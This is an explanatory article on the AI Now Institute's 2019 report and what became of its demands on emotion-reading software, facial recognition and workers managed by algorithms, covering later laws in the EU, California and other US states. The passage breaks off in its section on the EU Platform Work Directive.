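# The AI Now 2019 Report: its demands on emotion-reading software, facial recognition, workers' rights, climate and health data, and what became of them

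## What is the AI Now 2019 Report, and what did it ask for?

The *AI Now 2019 Report*, by Crawford, Dobbe and fourteen colleagues (2019), is a policy report on the social effects of artificial intelligence. The AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, published it on 12 December 2019. It reviews a year of disputes over AI in policing, housing, hiring, warehouse work, health care and border control, and uses them to make twelve recommendations for governments, companies and researchers. The best known is a ban on using affect recognition (software said to infer emotions or other inner states from a face, voice, gait or other bodily signal) in important decisions about people.

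Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute in 2017, a year after holding the first AI Now symposium and issuing the first AI Now report. Both worked in the industry they were studying. The title page of the *AI Now 2017 Report*, by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), lists Crawford at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google Open Research. Whittaker left Google in 2019 after helping to organise employee protests there. The university's engineering school counted the institute among its ten research centres, according to NYU Tandon's *AI Now symposium sends up a warning on harmful AI*. The institute's work fell into four areas: bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labour and automation, and safety and critical infrastructure.

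In the 2019 report, Crawford and colleagues brought together other people's research, journalism and court cases, and ran no experiments of their own. Much of the material had already been presented at the institute's symposium on 2 October. The founders' opening talk there, recorded in the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), had five themes: facial and affect recognition, the move from "AI bias" to justice, surveillance in cities and at borders, labour, and climate. Its evidence included a psychologist's survey of research on facial expressions, a lawsuit in Michigan, documents on face searches by the FBI, and news stories about pay cuts at Uber. Each of the report's claims is only as reliable as its source, and the sources vary a good deal.

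### The twelve recommendations

The AI Now 2019 Report directs seven of its twelve recommendations at public authorities, and two of those seven at companies as well. Only the first recommendation is for an outright ban. The second is for a moratorium on facial recognition, which would end once stated conditions are met. Facial recognition is software that identifies a person or checks an identity by comparing images of faces.

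| No. | What the authors asked for | Of whom | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities | Regulators | Ban |
| 2 | No facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until researchers have fully studied the risks and adequate rules exist | Governments and businesses | Moratorium |
| 3 | An end to systemic racism, misogyny and lack of diversity in the AI industry | AI companies | Structural change in the workplace |
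| 4 | Research on bias that goes past technical fixes to the politics and consequences of AI's use | Researchers | Wider research agenda |
| 5 | Public figures on the AI industry's climate impact | Governments | Compulsory disclosure |
| 6 | Power for workers to contest exploitative or invasive AI, with help from unions | Employers | Right to contest; collective bargaining |
| 7 | Power for tech workers to find out what they are building and to contest harmful uses of it | Tech companies | Right to know and to contest |
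| 8 | Wider privacy laws for biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person), covering public and private bodies alike | US states | Legislation |
| 9 | Rules for the merging of public and private surveillance | Lawmakers | Regulation and public oversight |
| 10 | Algorithmic impact assessments (studies of a system's likely effects, made before use) that take in climate, health and the displacement of residents | Governments and companies | Assessment |
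| 11 | An account of possible harms, and better records of where models and data come from | Machine learning researchers | Documentation |
| 12 | Informed consent for any use of personal data in health-related AI | Lawmakers | Consent |

The demand on diversity grew out of *Discriminating Systems*, an April 2019 study led by Sarah Myers West at the institute. It described a feedback loop between exclusionary workplaces and biased products.

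The AI Now 2019 Report criticized bias research because engineers adjust a dataset and then consider the problem solved. Rashida Richardson, the institute's policy director, and her team had found that police departments across the United States had probably fed predictive policing software with records from racist or corrupt policing. Deleting a variable would not correct those records, because the fault lies in the police work that produced them.

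Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera, was a clear target of the report's proposed rules on surveillance. In October 2019, the AI Now Institute counted over 400 police departments that had partnerships with Amazon. Their officers encouraged residents to buy the cameras and gained access to a portal of the footage.

That September, Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen had demonstrated the need to document models and data. Their app *ImageNet Roulette* let people upload a photograph and see which labels they would be given from ImageNet, the standard dataset for training object recognition. Many of the labels were racist or misogynist, and they had been in this widely used dataset for years.

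### From regulation to a ban

The institute had asked for less a year earlier. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called for "stringent regulation" of both facial and affect recognition, including national laws with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. Communities would have a right to reject the technology, and the threshold for consent would be high. The 2019 report treats the two technologies separately, asking for a ban on affect recognition and a moratorium on facial recognition.

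The chance to stop affect recognition before it was widely adopted probably explains the institute's jump from regulation to a ban better than new science does. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues were already calling the technology "debunked pseudoscience" and likening it to phrenology. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's 2019 survey of the research gave them firmer support for a view they already held. Politics had changed more. San Francisco passed the first facial recognition ban in May 2019 and two more cities followed, which made a ban look like something a legislature might pass. According to Inavate's *NYU report calls for strict curbs on AI emotion-detection software*, the institute made affect recognition its top priority because science could not justify the technology and there was still time to stop its wide adoption.

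The AI Now 2018 Report had asked consumer protection agencies to apply truth-in-advertising law to AI products, and had asked vendors to waive trade secrecy when they sell to governments. It had also called for oversight modeled on sector regulators such as those for aviation and road safety. None of these requests is among the twelve in the 2019 report. The 2019 report added recommendations on health data and compulsory climate disclosure, though the 2018 list had touched on energy use as part of a wider audit of AI's supply chain. It also dropped a request for companies to set up external ethics advisory boards, possibly because of what happened at Google in the months between the two reports.

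### The argument about power

The report's demands, on subjects as different as carbon reporting and doorbell cameras, are connected by a claim about who gains from AI. Inquirer's *Researchers call for harnessing, regulation of AI* quotes the central passage, which says AI is "placing information and control in the hands of those who already have power" and so widening inequality. Whittaker had made an early version of this argument in testimony to Congress.

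The reasoning is roughly that the employer, police force, landlord or welfare office that buys a system decides what it is for, and the people it will score or watch have no say. They often do not know the system exists, and if they find out, they cannot inspect it because the vendor can claim trade secrecy. The buyer learns more about them when the system works, but they are the ones harmed when it fails, and they must find the time and money to prove the error.

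Michigan installed a system called MiDAS to flag workers suspected of benefits fraud, and fired its entire fraud detection division to save money. According to the AI Now Institute, MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents, many of whom went bankrupt. They got redress only through litigation, which civil rights attorney Jennifer Lord had to take to the state's supreme court.

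The general thesis is harder to establish than the Michigan case. Crawford and colleagues collected instances of harm, which cannot show how often AI leaves the balance of power unchanged or shifts it the other way. It is also not always clear how much the software added. Michigan had power over benefit claimants long before MiDAS, and Crawford and Whittaker attributed the system to a larger set of austerity policies. The thesis is easier to defend as a default expectation that whoever pays for a system sets its purpose, unless a law or organised opposition prevents it. That reading explains why so many of the recommendations give somebody a right to refuse, to contest or to know.

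Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report* also summarizes the report as saying that most of the pressure for limits on AI came from community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, and that corporate ethics statements contributed little. In the 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues had already argued that ethics codes rarely come with enforcement or consequences, and that studies found they had little measurable effect on how developers work unless tied to real accountability.

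Google's ethics board was the obvious example. In late March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

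The episode shows that Google's staff could make the company reverse a public decision within days. It is much weaker evidence about whether ethics boards work, because this one never reviewed a product. The employees stopped an advisory council, but no AI system changed as a result. The example is also awkward for the institute, which had recommended external ethics advisory boards four months earlier. However, its 2018 proposal combined them with employee seats on the board of directors and independent monitoring, and Google offered neither.

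There is also evidence that seems to show an ethics statement holding a company back from a sale. In December 2018 Google said that it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition, and cited its AI principles in explaining why. Google had written those principles in June 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. So the pressure produced the principles, which may then have had some effect of their own. Separating the two effects would require comparing companies that had principles but no protests with companies that had protests but no principles, and Crawford and colleagues made no such comparison.

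Several of the year's other successes came about through law. Organisers campaigned for San Francisco's ban, but legislators had to pass it before it bound the city. A federal appeals court ruled that Facebook users could sue over the use of facial recognition on their photographs. Pressure and formal rules seem to have worked together more often than either worked alone, which fits the report's recommendations, since most of them call for rules. In a passage that The Next Web quoted, the report conceded that the spread of facial recognition and other risky AI had "barely slowed down" despite public concern and new regulation.

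Some of the report's authors had taken part in the movements they wrote about. Whittaker had organised at Google, and in its October talk the institute described its own research as a guide for tech workers' campaigns. This gave the authors good access to the movements, but also an interest in finding that the movements had worked.

### Reception

Press coverage was wide and mostly friendly. The Next Web restated the report's conclusions in stronger terms, describing the United States as a near total surveillance state. Two weeks later, the technology journalist Karen Hao took a similar view of the year in *In 2020, let’s stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (Hao, 2019), calling 2019 the year of the greatest grassroots pushback against harmful AI. "Ethics-washing" means publishing principles instead of changing conduct.

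Some coverage overstated the demands. Futurism's headline, *Facial Recognition Should Be Banned From Everyday Life*, matches neither of the first two recommendations. The report called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions and a temporary halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings.

Companies named in the report defended their products. Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition* reports that HireVue, which sells software for assessing video job interviews, told Reuters that its technology helps to remove human bias from hiring. Oxygen Forensics, which offers emotion detection to police, said that signs of anger or stress give investigators additional insight. Neither reply addresses the argument about power. Even if HireVue's software does make hiring fairer, the employer would still control it. BBC's *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted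 by law* reports that the British founder of a company developing its own emotion-sensing technology supported legal limits but wanted them to be nuanced. That founder disagreed only about how to draw the line. "Important decisions" is a broad phrase, and a regulator would have to say whether it covers, for instance, a clinical tool that a patient has chosen to use.

### After 2019

The 2019 report was the last in the AI Now Institute's yearly series. The institute then turned to publications on single topics, including a September 2020 collection on regulating biometrics. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, invited the institute's leaders to advise it. The institute has been independent of New York University since mid-2022. It says it is funded by foundation grants and takes no money from corporate donors. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers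 West, two of the 2019 report's sixteen authors, are now its co-executive directors. Whittaker, who went on to lead the messaging service Signal, remains chief advisor, and Crawford is no longer on the staff list.

The AI Now Institute resumed its surveys of the whole field in 2023 as Landscape reports, published about every two years. *Confronting Tech Power* came out in April 2023 and *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) in June 2025. Both titles keep the old theme of power, though the institute now worries more about its concentration in very few companies. No third Landscape report had appeared by late November 2026. The institute's output that year was largely testimony to legislators and shorter policy work, including an April toolkit (listed among its publications) for state and local governments that want to limit data centre construction.

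## Why did the report want emotion-reading banned and facial recognition halted, and did that happen?

Crawford and colleagues wanted a ban on emotion-reading software because scientists dispute its foundations. They said it should play no part in deciding who gets interviewed or hired, setting the price of insurance, assessing patients' pain, or judging students' performance at school. By December 2026 the European Union had banned it at work and in education, and California had passed a ban covering employees that starts in January 2027. Neither law bans its use in pricing insurance or assessing patients' pain. The moratorium on facial recognition never happened. Some American cities stopped their own agencies from using it, but a few places later reversed those decisions, and police and immigration officers now use it more than they did in 2019.

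### From a face to an emotion label

A typical affect recognition system finds a face in an image and marks points on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows. It uses the positions of these points to estimate which muscles have moved. Many systems use the catalogue of facial movements, called "action units", that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, in which a scowl consists mainly of lowered brows. Others skip this step and learn directly from the pixels. A classifier trained on photographs labelled by emotion then gives the face a score for each emotion, for example 0.8 for anger.

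The training labels usually come from actors who posed an emotion or from viewers who guessed at one. A system can therefore agree with viewers almost every time and still be wrong about what the person feels. Poor lighting or an odd camera angle can also distort the facial measurements, and a buyer may treat an anger score as a sign of something else, such as a bad fit for the job. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues noted that vendors also claimed to detect personality, mental health and "worker engagement". Those claims require a further inference from a few seconds of expression to a lasting trait or attitude.

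### The evidence on faces and feelings

The main scientific support for the ban is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of more than 1,000 studies by Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues, who came from different theoretical camps. They examined whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to that emotion, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. On average, people scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry. That is more often than chance, so a scowl is some evidence of anger. But people usually don't scowl when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke.

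Suppose an employer films 1,000 moments of work, and the employees are angry in 100 of them. A detector that caught every scowl would flag 30 of the angry moments and miss the 70 in which people didn't scowl. If people also scowled in 10% of the other 900 moments, the detector would add 90 false alarms, and only 30 of its 120 alerts would be correct. If they scowled in only 1% of those moments, there would be nine false alarms, and about three quarters of the alerts would be correct. The detector would still miss 70 angry moments, and a better camera would not help because the detector already catches every scowl.

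For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran 400 photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial products, Microsoft's Face API and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players on average, and Microsoft's system rated them as more contemptuous. Racial differences remained when Rhue compared players with similar smiles, so an employer who used such scores would risk discriminating without knowing it. The test cannot show how accurate either product was, because Rhue had no record of what the players felt.

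Other researchers have serious evidence of more order in facial expressions. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used a neural network to annotate about six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular situations. For example, the expression that viewers call pain tended to appear with weightlifting, and the one they call concentration with martial arts. About 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. Facial movements are evidently not random, and it would be wrong to claim that they mean nothing.

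The study's results still fall well short of what a hiring product needs. The network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The study found patterns across millions of clips, whereas an employer wants to know about one applicant in a single interview. Both findings can be true, just as men and women differ in average height but height is a poor way to tell a particular person's sex.

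Newer systems combine the face with the voice and the words, which should help, because Barrett and colleagues objected partly that a face means little without its context. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal language models on some 6,000 video clips in *MME-Emotion*, and the best model scored 39.3% on recognition. Models have improved a great deal since, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do at the end of 2026. The labels are a more lasting problem, because most tests of this kind count an answer as correct when it matches what an annotator saw or an actor intended. Even a score of 100% on such a test would not show how well a model reads private feelings.

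### Would a ban still make sense if the software worked?

The 2019 report bases its recommendation on emotion-reading software on the weakness of the science. Its wider argument about power gives another reason, that an employer, school or insurer should not be able to read the feelings of people who depend on it. Greater accuracy would weaken the first argument but strengthen the second, because an employer with a reliable detector could find out who resents a new shift pattern or is thinking of leaving.

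Supporters of the technology can argue that human interviewers also read faces, with the same errors and less consistency. That is a fair point about hiring, although a product applies the same error to every applicant, while an interviewer sees one candidate at a time. Supporters can also point to uses that benefit the person observed, such as PainChek, an Australian phone app that scores pain in people with dementia who cannot describe it, partly from their facial movements. If the app works, it gives nurses a reason to treat these patients.

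The argument about power is therefore strong for hiring, discipline and insurance prices, where the buyer's interests often conflict with those of the person on camera. It is weak for pain, where patient and nurse usually want the same thing and the main worry is that a wrong score will lead someone to withhold treatment. Grading falls in between. A single ban on all four uses made good sense in 2019, when none of the products had earned much trust. If the software became accurate, most of the case for banning it in pain assessment would disappear, but there would still be a case for stopping employers from reading workers' emotions.

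### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems meant for medical or safety purposes. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DigiconAsia's *EU begins active enforcement of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) made the common mistake of describing the rule as a total ban on emotion recognition.

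Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains the limits in unusual detail in its guidance on the article, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025). The guidance gives both of the arguments above as reasons for the ban, that a smile does not always mean someone is happy and that employees and students are in a weaker position than the people who run the institution. The second reason explains why, under the guidance, the ban covers a shop's cashiers but not its customers, even though a customer's smile is no easier to read.

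The Danish agency interprets "workplace" to include job interviews, home offices and video meetings. In one of its examples, a company films meetings to find employees with low enthusiasm, which is illegal even if nobody loses a job over it. The European rule goes further here than the 2019 report, which objected to the use of affect recognition in important decisions. Software can still legally count how often an employee smiles, as long as it doesn't infer what the employee feels.

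The article covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It doesn't stop an employer from running software that detects frustration in written messages. The exception for medicine and safety applies only if the system contributes substantially to life or health and no suitable alternative exists. A tool that helps an employee with autism recognize emotions could qualify, but one that reports job satisfaction to managers could not. The guidance counts pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects tiredness in pilots.

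Enforcement has begun, at least in Denmark. In September 2026 the agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, with telemarketing among the sectors. The emotion rule would be hard to apply there, because the ban protects the employee but not the customer, and a call carries both their voices. The inspections are a sign of active supervision, but they do not measure how many employers comply.

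### California's ban for employees

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, and from collecting neural data, which are measurements of activity in the nervous system. The law also covers public employers, including cities and the University of California. It sets no start date, so California's usual date of 1 January 2027 applies.

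ABC News described the ban as one on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the statute isn't limited to biometric data. Its definition of a surveillance tool covers employees' communications as well as their bodies. Software that infers anger from a worker's emails therefore appears to be illegal in California but outside Europe's ban.

In other respects AB 1883 is the weaker law. Its definition of an employee does not mention job applicants, so it probably does not cover video interviews, the use that had drawn the most criticism in 2019. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, but the statute does not define a violation. A company that monitored 10,000 employees could face a fine of up to $5 million if each employee counted as a violation, but a trivial one if each tool did. The law exempts aircraft development and defence, space and national security work, where a federal rule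 or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary. It also preserves the use of surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which an employer could try to stretch to cover emotion detection.

Earlier versions of the bill, as listed in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), restricted facial recognition and the analysis of workers' gait and gave employees a right to sue, but legislators removed these provisions. The final text still mentions an employee recovering the penalty, but it expressly empowers only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the law.

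Supporters in the legislature relied more on the argument about power than on the science. In April 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), by objecting that people should not have to give up their privacy for a job. Other laws overlap with the ban. The EU's Platform Work Directive restricts the use of data on platform workers' emotions, and from July 2027 California's SB 947 bars systems that predict workers' emotional state, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

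The table sets the four uses from the 2019 report against the EU ban and AB 1883.

| Use named in 2019 | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview or hire | Banned when the system uses biometric data | Probably not covered, since applicants are not employees |
| Setting insurance prices | Not banned | Not covered |
| Assessing patients' pain | Not banned; pain does not count as an emotion | Not covered |
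| Judging students' performance | Banned when the system uses biometric data | Not covered, though school staff are |

The EU has met the demand for two of the four uses, and California's AB 1883 has met it for none of them in full. AB 1883 protects people who already have a job, whom the report's four examples did not mention. The AI Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which places duties on their makers and users, and it requires whoever deploys them to inform the people exposed. An insurer could meet those duties and still use the software. Article 5(1)(f) also does not cover policing, except where a police force monitors its own staff, although Whittaker and colleagues had listed policing as a worrying use in 2018.

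### Companies that withdrew first

HireVue and Microsoft gave up some of their products before any of these laws applied. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. HireVue said its research had found that facial analysis added little once software could analyse applicants' words. This is useful evidence for the critics because HireVue had an interest in finding the opposite. The decision did not resolve the argument about power, because HireVue went on scoring interviews for employers.

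In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion detection from its Face service, one of the two products that Rhue had tested. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy. It kept the feature available for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Amazon continued to offer emotion labels in its Rekognition service, with a warning in the documentation that they describe how a face looks and not what the person feels. As is usual when a company withdraws a feature voluntarily, customers who still wanted it could switch to another supplier.

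### The moratorium on facial recognition

Facial recognition posed a different problem from emotion-reading software because it often does work. The AI Now Institute said companies and governments stepped up their use of the technology in 2019, including in public housing. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn fought their landlord's plan to scan faces at the door, and the landlord dropped it that November. A week after the AI Now report came out, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a test of 189 algorithms. In many of them, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others. A false match can lead police to jail the wrong person, as happened to Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020.

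The moratorium was to last until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules existed, but Crawford and colleagues did not say which studies would be enough, what the rules should contain or who would decide. Vendors and opponents could therefore have disagreed about whether the conditions had been met within a year or ever could be. This vagueness matters more as the software improves, because lower error rates address the objection about false matches but also make it easier to identify everyone at a demonstration, a risk that testing cannot remove.

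American cities came closest to adopting the demand to halt facial recognition. In 2019, Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed San Francisco in banning their own departments from using it, but these bans did not apply to shops, landlords or federal agents. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Members of Congress introduced a federal moratorium bill in June 2020 and reintroduced it in later sessions, but Congress did not pass it.

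In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until a national law existed. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft's condition was clearer than the institute's, since anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law. Police could still buy from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, so the pauses did little to reduce the supply.

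Some governments soon loosened their restrictions. Virginia largely barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then let them use it under conditions from July 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in 2022, when concern about crime was high, the city allowed it again for investigations of violent crime. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the amended rules did not appear to permit. This suggests that limits on how police use the technology can be harder to enforce than a ban.

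Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law to allow these uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Searches of recorded footage fall under lighter rules. The institute said regulation of this kind should come before any use. The restrictions are not a moratorium, because they have no end date and do not depend on further research.

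Use of facial recognition has grown elsewhere. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50. In the United States, immigration officers use an app, Mobile Fortify, to compare photographs taken in the street with government databases. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that month that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

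The 2019 report also recommended that other states copy the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to get written consent before they collect faceprints or similar data, and lets people sue for $1,000 or more if a company fails to do so. The act exempts government bodies. The report proposed extending such laws to them, which would have covered the police.

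## What did the report ask for workers, and what have they gained?

Crawford and colleagues wanted workers managed by AI to be able to contest it with unions' help. They also wanted the engineers who build AI to be able to find out how it is used and contest those uses. Managed workers have since won new legal rights in several American states and in the European Union, though the European rights are mostly on paper so far. Engineers have won some protection when they report serious dangers, but apparently no right to know what customers do with their work.

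### How software sets the pace

Amazon's warehouses were the best-known case of algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, pace, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. Each worker has an hourly target for items handled, called the "rate". The software sets the pace and changes it daily, according to Vice's *Workers Need to Unionize to Protect Themselves from Algorithmic Bosses*. Amazon said its goals reflected measures such as customer demand and location, as Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports. A handheld scanner records the time of every item, so the software can compare the worker's speed with the target and spot long gaps between scans. Workers who are too slow get a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal.

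Suppose the rate is 100 items an hour and a worker spends 12 minutes walking to the toilet and back. To meet the target, the worker has to handle all 100 items in the remaining 48 minutes, a pace of 125 an hour. A blocked aisle or a broken scanner has the same effect unless somebody corrects the record.

Lecher (2019), in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*, quoted a letter in which an attorney for Amazon said the company had fired "hundreds" of employees at one warehouse in 13 months for missing productivity quotas, and that its system generated the warnings and terminations automatically. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the system, but how much that protected workers depended on how often supervisors did so. An organiser in Minnesota told Vice that Amazon fired people who fell behind three times in a day.

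Amazon continued to use this method. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, interviewed a British warehouse worker who had to meet a work rate without really knowing how Amazon calculated it. In Canada, PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal Amazon documents on software that automatically identifies workers for termination.

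The report's other main case was a supply room at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where a contractor, Canon, employed people to unpack and pick items such as nappies and IV bags. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In the basement of CHOP, warehouse workers say they’re held to impossible* (2019) reports that they had to pick 250 "lines" a shift, a line being one type of item in any quantity, and reach a group score of 1.2. A former supervisor said a computer generated the score, but the workers did not know how. A lower score seems to have meant faster work, and the target had been an easier 1.5 a year earlier. The workers said that a holiday, a new colleague or a badly staffed shift could make the target impossible to meet, and that they got written up when they missed it. One new worker skipped his breaks to keep up, and he lost more time whenever supervisors called him away from work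 to discuss a write-up.

There is a reasonable case for such targets. Hospitals are under pressure to cut costs outside patient care, and Fred Landgraf, a supply chain specialist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that closer measurement had mostly been good for them. The usual standard had risen from 20 lines an hour to 40. But Landgraf also said managers should adjust staffing when demand is predictably high, and the Canon workers complained that their score made no allowance for high demand.

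### How software sets pay

Delivery apps calculate pay separately for each job, and the worker usually cannot see the formula. In 2019 Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, both used customers' tips to cover part of the pay they had guaranteed. A DoorDash courier might accept a delivery with a guaranteed $6.85, which DoorDash paid in full if the customer didn't tip. If the customer tipped $3, DoorDash paid only $3.85 and the courier still got $6.85, so the tip in effect went to DoorDash. The courier got more than $6.85 only if the tip was over $5.85, because DoorDash always paid at least $1.

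Instacart paid one shopper 80 cents for a job because the customer had tipped $10. It dropped the practice in February 2019 after workers publicised it, and DoorDash followed later that year. In 2025 DoorDash agreed to pay $16.75 million to settle a case with New York's attorney general over its handling of tips.

Vice reported that some gig workers' earnings fell by more than half as companies adjusted their pay formulas. Whittaker told Vice that drivers had leased cars and quit other jobs before the cuts, which made it hard to leave. But the AI Now 2019 Report acknowledged that platform work in India can pay better than the alternatives, so a law that shrank the industry could hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. This is a good reason to give workers power over their conditions, as the report proposed, and to be more careful about closing the platforms down.

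A union can negotiate over a formula that a single courier cannot see. UPS tracks its drivers' stops, reversing speeds and seat belts, but their union, the Teamsters, won a contract that bars the company from firing anyone based on that data. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that workplace AI laws need a stronger right to unionise alongside them. The AI Now 2019 Report asked companies to stop obstructing unions, but after workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse voted for a union in April 2022, the company contested the result and refused for years to bargain.

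### Drivers, AB 5 and Proposition 22

Uber drivers in Los Angeles went on strike in March 2019 after the company cut their pay from 80 to 60 cents a mile. Drivers in many other cities went on strike that May, just before Uber went public. In September California passed AB 5, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. A ride-hailing company would struggle to show that driving is outside its usual business. Employees get a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance, but AB 5 did not regulate the software that companies used to manage them.

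Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure to exempt their drivers from being classed as employees. They argued that drivers wanted to choose their own hours and that employment would leave work for fewer of them. About 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020. It made app drivers independent contractors with a few benefits, including pay of at least 120% of the minimum wage, plus an allowance per mile. The pay guarantee covers only the time between accepting a job and finishing it. With a minimum wage of $15, a driver is guaranteed $18 before mileage for a full hour of jobs, but only $12 if 20 minutes of that hour are spent waiting. California's supreme court upheld the measure in 2024.

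The legislature then passed AB 1340, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. It lets ride-hailing drivers in California form a union and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. This is closer to the report's sixth recommendation than AB 5 was, since drivers could use it to negotiate over pay formulas and account closures. The law does not cover food delivery workers.

### Warehouse quota laws

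California passed the first warehouse quota law, AB 701, in 2021, despite objections from the state's retailers that it would worsen supply delays, raise prices and lead to job losses. Since January 2022, large warehouse employers have had to tell workers in writing what each quota is and what can happen if they miss it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who think a quota has done this can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws between 2022 and 2024.

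These laws would have answered much of the Canon workers' complaint, since an employer covered by them has to explain a number like 1.2. Employers can still set a fast pace, as long as workers can take their breaks and work safely. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and compared workers with their peers. If that argument succeeded, employers could avoid the notice requirement by comparing workers with each other instead of setting a fixed quota.

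Supporters expected the laws to reduce injuries. Before any of the laws existed, the news organisation Reveal obtained Amazon's internal safety records, and the AI Incident Database includes its findings. In 2019 Amazon's American fulfilment centres recorded 14,000 injuries serious enough to require days off or lighter duties, a rate of 7.7 per 100 employees. That was nearly double the industry standard and 33% higher than in 2016.

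Those figures reveal a serious problem, but we cannot tell from them whether quota laws help. Amazon says its rate of recordable injuries fell by about a third between 2019 and 2024. That companywide figure includes states without a quota law, and the company was also changing its equipment and safety programmes. A fair test would compare similar warehouses in states with and without a law, before and after it took effect. No such study seems to have settled the question, so the gain workers can count on is better information.

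### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, regulates the employment status of app workers and the software that manages them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. If a platform controls the work, the law will presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The platform must also explain how its automated systems judge people, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Workers can contest important decisions and have a human review them. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, even when the data come from written messages.

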